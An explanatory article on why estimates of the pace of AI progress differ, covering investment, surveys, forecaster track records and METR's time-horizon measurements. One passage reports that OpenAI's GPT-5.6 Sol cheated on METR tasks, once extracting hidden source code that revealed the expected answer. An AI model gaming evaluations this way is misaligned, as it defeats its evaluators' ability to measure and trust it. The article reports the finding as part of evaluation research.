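# Disagreement about how fast AI is advancing and what it means for governance

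## What is meant by the pace of AI progress and by a shared understanding of it

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which artificial intelligence and people's use of it change. People who build, study, regulate and work with AI systems give very different estimates of that speed. The differences matter for governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements through which people try to steer a technology. A rule that takes two years to write may be out of date by the time it is finished if the technology has changed a great deal. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and much of it arises because people use "pace" to mean several different quantities.

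Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI models, which are trained computer programs that can do many kinds of task, from conversation to writing software. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Governments adopted a similar definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), where the frontier consists mainly of general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition refers to "today's" models, a rule about frontier models applies to different models each year.

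A model's capability is what it can do when people test it or use it well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that capability always refers to specific conditions, which can matter a lot. In *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), the investor Nathan Benaich describes a controlled study in which researchers changed only the tools, background information and feedback that one model, GLM-5.1, received. Its success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%.

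Those 100 tasks came from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. According to Benaich, models now approach the maximum score within months on tests designed to challenge them for years. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score too high to be told apart. After that, scores barely move even if the models keep improving.

### Four things that can be fast or slow

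Pace can mean the growth of inputs: computing power, data, better training methods, and the money that pays for them. Bengio and colleagues put the growth in computing power used to train the largest models at about fivefold a year. They also cite a 2024 estimate that training methods become two to six times more efficient each year, so the same performance takes half to a sixth as much computing power. Inputs are fairly easy to count, but users wouldn't notice them directly.

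Five times the computing power does not make a model five times as capable, and there is no agreed unit for measuring capability. Capability is also uneven across tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that performed at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Any single figure for the growth of capability is therefore an average that depends on which tasks were chosen.

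Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use by people, firms and governments. It depends on prices, habits, skills, law and trust as well as on the models. It can continue for years after capability has stopped growing, or hardly start while capability is growing quickly.

The last sense of pace is how quickly AI affects the economy and safety. Economic effects mostly follow diffusion, because a model that few firms use cannot change employment much. Some safety effects can come sooner. One group of attackers with a capable model can do damage before most businesses have tried it, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Someone worried about jobs therefore has good reason to track a different measure of pace from someone worried about cyberattacks.

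### Level, rate and acceleration

Each of these quantities has a level (how much there is now), a rate (how quickly the level is changing) and an acceleration (whether the rate is changing). People can agree on one of these and disagree on the others.

Suppose two analysts, Ruth and Tomas, track each year's best model on a benchmark with no maximum score. Both find that the best model of 2026 scores 80. For earlier years, Ruth uses the scores recorded when each model was new. Tomas reruns the old models with modern tools, much as the researchers did with GLM-5.1, and finds that they were better than anyone had noticed.

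| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gain in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's scores | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Tomas's scores | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 |

Ruth and Tomas agree about the 2026 model, but Ruth sees four times the yearly gain that Tomas sees. If each extends the pattern, Tomas expects a score of 90 in 2027 and Ruth expects 160.

Whether AI is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Tomas gets the same 10 points every year, so he sees no acceleration in points. Ruth's yearly gains are 10, 20 and 40 points, so in points her progress is speeding up. But her scores also double every year, and a colleague who thinks in multiples would be equally right to call that steady progress.

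### Autumn 2026, described four ways

Real months can be as awkward to describe as Ruth's series. Take the autumn of 2026, starting with inputs.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, planned to spend as much as $828 billion on data centers, chips and other infrastructure during the year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense. Without SpaceX, the total was above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

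*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the same four companies' spending by quarter, which shows how fast it is growing. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before and 22% more than in the previous quarter. Growth of 84% over a year is about 16.5% a quarter, so growth sped up in the third quarter. The acceleration may have been brief. The companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year and had already spent more than $515 billion, which leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as in the third. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft trimmed its plan because other firms were late in delivering capacity, which partly explains the expected slowdown.

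The season's main event in AI capability came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and through that how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write an argument so precisely that a computer checks every step.

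A computer check shows only that the statement it was given has been proved, so volunteers also checked the statement. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the hypothesis was worded correctly in Mathlib (the shared library of mathematics written in Lean), that Alpöge's code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo recorded his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, separately written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations. Together, these checks show that the proof is correct.

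In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a list of things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. That item was out of date within nine months, and perhaps sooner, since Williams notes that OpenAI had already released a solution to another celebrated problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September. Judged by the best results of the best models, progress that year was very fast. But a famous proof shows only what AI can do at its best, and a specialist mathematician also worked on this one, so it is weak evidence about how an ordinary model performs in everyday use.

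Even within mathematics, understanding why the proof works is taking longer than checking it, which took about a day. The draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems had reached 265 pages by November 22, and the central inequality still depended on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove.

The pace of diffusion looked different again. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of charts by the consultancy Kent Applied, cites the US Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks to October 4, in which 24.6% of businesses used AI, up from 17.3% eleven months earlier. In slightly older Bureau figures, collected between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed the size of their workforce over the previous six months, as the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in *AI and Employment* (2026).

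A number theorist or a chip seller could call AI progress in these months very fast, and a labor economist could call it slow, without either getting a fact wrong. But they could easily misunderstand each other. The number theorist takes "slow" to be about what models can do and concludes that the economist is unaware of recent advances, while the economist takes "very fast" to be about jobs and asks for evidence of layoffs.

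### Three grades of shared understanding

Clarifying the terms would remove some of the disagreement. But people can also share an understanding to different degrees, and how fully they share it matters in practice when they have to act together.

At the lowest grade of shared understanding, people hold the same view but don't know that others share it. For example, the boards of two rival AI companies might each conclude that models are improving faster than anyone can test them for safety. Each may well believe that it is the only one to think so.

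At the next grade, each board also knows that the other holds the view, perhaps because each has seen a leaked memo from its rival. This is an improvement, but a shaky one, because neither board knows that the other has read its memo. Each is therefore unsure what its rival thinks it believes, and so cannot predict how the rival will behave.

The highest grade of shared understanding is common knowledge, a term from game theory meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A single public event can create common knowledge, even though nobody can think an endless series of thoughts. If both boards hear the same announcement in the same room, each sees the other hearing it, so neither has to wonder what the other knows.

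The checking of the Riemann proof went through roughly these stages in a day. People who compiled the code at home knew that it compiled. As dozens of them posted their results, they learned that others had found the same. A joint public statement followed, and a mathematician who reads it can assume that colleagues have read it too.

People can agree on facts, such as the correctness of the proof or the sum that four companies spent in a quarter, and still disagree about how to measure progress. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. By Tabarrok's account, measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%. The jump came from the new question rather than a sudden change in what firms did. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*,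 therefore plots the results before and after the change as two separate lines and warns that they are not comparable. Neither set of results shows which question better captures "using AI".

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and they find little consensus among experts about which is most likely. Even their figures for computing power, the easiest input to count, differ widely. If fivefold yearly growth continues until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times as much computing power as now, but elsewhere they cite forecasts that it could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits. The larger figure is about what five years of fivefold growth would give, and the smaller is exactly what three years would give. Two readers who agree about past progress could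 therefore have expectations that differ by a factor of about 25.

The grades apply separately to facts, measures and forecasts. It is close to common knowledge among specialists that the Riemann proof is correct, but the experts do not reach even the lowest grade on forecasts to 2030.

Governments made a shared understanding an official aim in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first of the UK government's five objectives for the meeting was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They undertook to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks and to sustain it as capabilities grow. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the same summit.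 Because the declaration was joint and public, each government knows what the others agreed to. The declaration refers to the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" but doesn't give a figure for that rate, a way to measure it or a forecast.

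## How far apart estimates of AI progress are

Several groups have since tried to estimate how fast AI is advancing, which the governments at Bletchley left open. Some of the dates they give are more than twenty years apart. The gap is partly real disagreement and partly a result of the groups answering different questions, so the comparison below starts with two groups that answered the same ones.

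### Anthropic's staff and the American public

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly identical questions in August 2026. Park (2026) details the methods in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the paper. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the adults online, using a panel that people choose to join. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US adult population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Weighting can't correct for every difference between people who join the panel and other adults, and adults who don't use the internet couldn't take part. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled its own staff across all departments, asked all respondents about 2030, and didn't weight their answers.

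The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. For the first topic, the researchers listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. They asked only what would be technically possible, whether or not any company used it.

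The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now. On most other things they were far apart.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
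| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only adults who use AI at work.

Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them when calculating each percentage. Had they been included, the 39% would have been between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question.

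The researchers calculated the growth figures of 5.4% and 17.1% by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model and taking the median result. Nobody in either group forecast those figures directly. The calculation included only people who had answered every question the model needed, which was 3,259 adults, or about six in ten of those who got the 2030 version. They may not be typical of everyone who got it.

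The public's figure of 5.4% growth in 2030 is well below the staff's 17.1%, but it is still more than double the rate in a scenario without AI. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts Anthropic's scenarios from the same modeling work. Without AI, the US economy grows from about $31.0 trillion in January 2026 to $33.6 trillion in January 2030, or roughly 2% a year. In the most extreme scenario, it reaches $44.4 trillion, growing about 9.4% a year. If growth of 17.1% continued, the economy would double in less than four and a half years.

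Anthropic sells AI, so it gains when customers and investors expect a lot from the technology. It also chose the questions and built the growth model, and one of the paper's authors, the economist Anton Korinek, advises the company. However, an outside firm collected the public's answers, and the main finding is that most of the public does not share the company's expectations.

The choice of staff as a comparison group is a bigger problem. They build and use frontier models every day, but they also chose to work at Anthropic and passed its selection process. All applicants have a culture interview that assesses their values, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic面试流程曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report. One applicant had to say how they would feel if Anthropic gave up AI for safety and its shares became worthless. That question tests values, not forecasts, but someone who doesn't expect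 AI to change much has little reason to apply. The 91% may partly reflect what staff believed before they joined, and a single survey can't separate that from what they learned on the job.

Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of the link was nearly the same. The two groups seem to disagree much more about what AI will do than about how that would affect jobs.

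Opinion polls on AI often measure how people feel about the pace of progress rather than how fast they think it is. AP-NORC, the polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported in October 2026 that most US adults think AI is developing too fast. To answer that question, people compare the speed they see with the speed they would like. A person who expects AI to take over a tenth of their job by 2030 may find that too fast, while a person who expects it to take over nearly everything may be impatient. In the same month, the survey company CivicScience polled more than 7,300 adults for a new index of feeling about AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but people who thought it would create jobs were outnumbered by 30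 points. A politician who reads "too fast" as evidence that voters foresee rapid progress could easily be wrong, since worry about jobs would produce the same answer.

### Whether people disagree about the present or the future

The capability answers suggest that Anthropic's staff and the public agree about the present and disagree about the future. The answers about saved time fit this pattern less well, because staff were more than twice as likely as other people who use AI at work to say that a task now takes a quarter of the time or less. Both groups may think a model can write a decent program but differ in how much time they have seen AI save at work.

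Park reports that beliefs about time savings contribute more to the gap between the 5.4% and 17.1% growth figures than any other set of answers, including those about future capability. The staff's experience is also unusual. In *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, Zhou (2026) cites a second company report that AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were logging six times as many working hours inside Anthropic as its human employees by August 2026.

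People who disagree about today's AI can, in principle, settle the matter now by rerunning a test together or by timing workers with and without AI tools. If they agree about today's models but disagree about those of 2030, no test of today's models will be decisive. They can still examine each other's reasons, check who has forecast well before, or wait.

Even if forecasters agreed with one another, a lot of uncertainty would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in AI experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. If variation here means variance, it would halve if all the experts moved to the same central forecast but stayed as unsure as before. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and a better guide to how wide the range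 looks, would shrink by only about 29%.

### 2027, 2047 and 2050

Murphy and colleagues' panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Since the summer of 2025, the institute has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the results of the eighth round. One question was when AI will outperform professionals who are better than 90% of their colleagues, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

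Five months later the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gave a date two decades earlier for a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of the project's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development.

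Much of the gap between the estimates comes from the word "every". AI research is one occupation, while the panel's milestone requires AI to surpass the best people in every occupation, including the one where that takes longest. Suppose AI has a 99% chance of reaching that level by 2035 in each of 100 occupations, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it does so in all 100 is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. The real figure would be higher, because the chances are not independent and a better model helps with many occupations at once. Still, a person could expect AI to surpass nearly all office workers within ten years and forecast a much later date for the panel's milestone.

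The panel also gave its dates on the assumption that the milestone comes this century. Without that condition, its median date would be later, and the gap with the AI Futures Project would be wider. For example, someone who sees an 80% chance that the milestone comes this century, and thinks that if it does it is equally likely to come before or after 2050, sees only a 40% chance of reaching it by 2050.

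The forecasts also date from different months. The panelists answered in April and May, and the AI Futures forecasters have changed their estimates a lot since then. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028.

Some real disagreement remains after these adjustments. The AI Futures forecasters expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems, and the full title of their update puts it in 2027. If they are right, lawyers and accountants seem unlikely to stay ahead of AI for another twenty years. Someone who holds to the 2047 estimate therefore probably believes either that automated researchers will come much later or that they will speed up everything else far less. Events by the end of 2027 can test the first belief, but nobody can test the second directly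 until automated researchers exist.

Small changes in wording can also mislead the people who run a survey. In the panel's first round, panelists were asked to predict how panelists would later judge the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as direct probabilities of slow, moderate or rapid progress. It corrected this after a reader objected on the forum that carried *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

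### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The project publishes its reasons when it changes its forecasts, so readers can see what the dates depend on. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) mainly forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

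Their method started from the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that a model completes with a given probability. The forecasters estimated how quickly the horizon was doubling and how long it would have to be for a model to count as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. He made the second change on judgment, because a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by a little over six months, about a third of the total shift.

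By August the forecasters were less confident in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They preferred to start from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They subtracted one from the speedup and estimated how quickly the remainder doubles. A programmer working at 1.5 times normal speed has a remainder of 0.5, and further doublings bring the speed to 2, 3 and then 5 times normal. The new method moved their dates only slightly.

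The November change was much larger, and it came from an estimate of the current pace of AI progress. METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, had judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, the case for 2027 would be a good deal weaker. The most dramatic forecast here therefore depends heavily on a current pace that METR knows only roughly, and measuring it better could narrow the disagreement.

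### Who has been right so far

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a forecast of AI progress that looked too slow within weeks. She predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks, at 50% reliability, at the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. She allowed for a recent speedup and predicted 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the figure would be between 15 and 40.

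In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median forecast. Reaching her median would take just one more doubling in the remaining ten months, when even the slow long-run trend gave nearly two doublings a year. By March she expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. The February estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would mean hardly any progress since the previous model. Cotra put more weight on a simpler count. Of 19 tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once.

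Larger groups have made the same kind of mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about a long list of future events, including AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did this in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, as the institute (2025) later reported. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's newer panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. This happened about a year after the forecast. A 60% forecast for something that happens is not a bad one, but the median expert still saw a 40% chance that it would not happen within fifteen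 years.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviews 18 months of predictions, including his own. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took between six and eighteen.

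AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives those leaders a worse record. The website had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026, and four had failed. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The only correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal.

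Five predictions is a very small sample, and the website features the most attention-grabbing ones. Any list of settled predictions will also tend to overrepresent bold ones whose deadlines have passed. A prediction that something will happen "by 2025" can be proved wrong by January 2026, but a prediction of "not before 2045" can be proved wrong early only if the event happens.

The two records are easier to reconcile because they mostly cover different kinds of prediction. The forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about capability: a mathematics contest, a famous proof, the length of a programming task. Three of the four failures on the website's list, all but Musk's, were about AI doing people's jobs, which depends on diffusion as well as capability. Amodei's prediction was also closer than the word "failed" suggests, at least at Anthropic. According to Zhou, by the autumn of 2026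 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company added to its own software. Radiologists, however, were still at work five years after the date Hinton gave.

The forecasters who expected the fastest progress could still be wrong about 2027. The forecasts Todd scored all covered the same 18 months. If AI happened to advance unusually quickly in that period, the cautious forecasts would all have failed together, and their number would add little to the evidence.

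## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

To judge whether those 18 months were unusual, people need a measure that covers many years and has no maximum score. Cotra's forecast and the AI Futures Project's earlier method both relied on METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of task they can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart of time horizons to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The chart also helped build support for slowing AI development. But the time horizons it plots are statistical estimates rather than physical measurements, so the details of the method matter.

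### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR researchers introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files contains commands for the computer to run, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every answer.

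METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. It usually collects about four attempts at each task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.

METR then gives each AI model the same tasks. The model works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and see the results. METR runs the model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and records how often the model succeeds.

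Longer tasks are usually harder, so the success rate falls as human time rises. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time in minutes that a task takes a human, p is the probability that the model completes it, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by b each time the task's length doubles. When p is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

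For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The only curve of this kind that passes through both points has *a* at about 4.0 and *b* at about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

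The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit a trend. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months and about 10 for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

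Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. A horizon of 12 hours must grow by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings, to reach that length. That takes about 27 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

### The first estimates and their revision

In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, the horizon would pass a working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

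METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the work.

With the new tasks, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and some changed a lot. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The testing software may also have affected the results. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with METR's old software and 164 with its new software, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely.

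Because the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, the trend became steeper. The table gives the doubling time in days.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The two suites agree on the doubling time for the whole period partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. Starting the trend in 2024 rather than 2019 has a larger effect, cutting the doubling time by about half with either suite.

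METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better, but part of the apparent acceleration in AI progress comes from the change of tasks.

### Running out of hard tasks

A month after the revision, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to saturating the new suite. The estimate of the model's horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval was 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for the previous model, Opus 4.5.

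The interval widened because the model failed too rarely. To locate the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs a good number of tasks on both sides of it, but Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest ones at least once. METR finds the interval by recalculating the horizon many times on random samples of its tasks and attempts. A sample that leaves out most of the failures gives a very long horizon.

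The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings, so this one estimate was compatible with levels of capability about two years apart at the seven-month rate, or 13 months apart at the 3.6-month rate. In April, the journalist Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The following month, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR added no later models to the original chart.

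In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks ready to use. The same month, METR (2026) started to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. On its standard scaffold, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon can be much longer if such runs count as successes rather than failures.

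More hard tasks would help, but they are expensive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays the people it times $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. Four successful attempts would therefore cost $12,000 to $40,000 for a 40-hour task, and $50,000 to $167,000 for a task that takes a working month. Failed attempts add to the cost, and in the original study nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed. Somebody also has to design each task, write a program to score it, and find experts who are free for a month.

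The new tasks also don't stay hard for long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a suite with tasks twice as long stays useful for only 3.6 more months. METR would need tasks ten times as long to gain a year, and timing how long people take on each one would cost about ten times as much.

Very long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that nobody can easily split, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that few large software projects meet this standard. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month's work and do the parts at the same time. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, models that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts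 that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project that cleanly could itself take two months. Still, the possibility makes time horizons beyond a few weeks harder to interpret.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new tests of public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks.

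*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is still fast, but it is slower than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for models released since 2024, so the new figure is not evidence of a further speedup.

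In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, and in March she raised that to more than 100. If a working week is 40 hours, the result falls between the two, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed since both forecasts. Going from 40 hours to a working month would take about two more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would happen in mid-2027, and even at seven months each, in early 2028. Both dates are earlier than the earliest one in the 2025 paper.

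The results were much weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI capability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

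Models improved somewhat even here. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. The staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than what they would want in their own work. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

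METR had noticed a similar weakness in June, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

One explanation for the gap is how the models are trained. Companies have improved their models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer immediately, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so they covered the kind of work this training improves most directly.

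### One chart, several readings

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete software tasks of about half an hour. METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at more than five hours. Much of the difference comes from how reliably an agent must succeed. METR's 80% horizons, including GPT-5's, are about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons.

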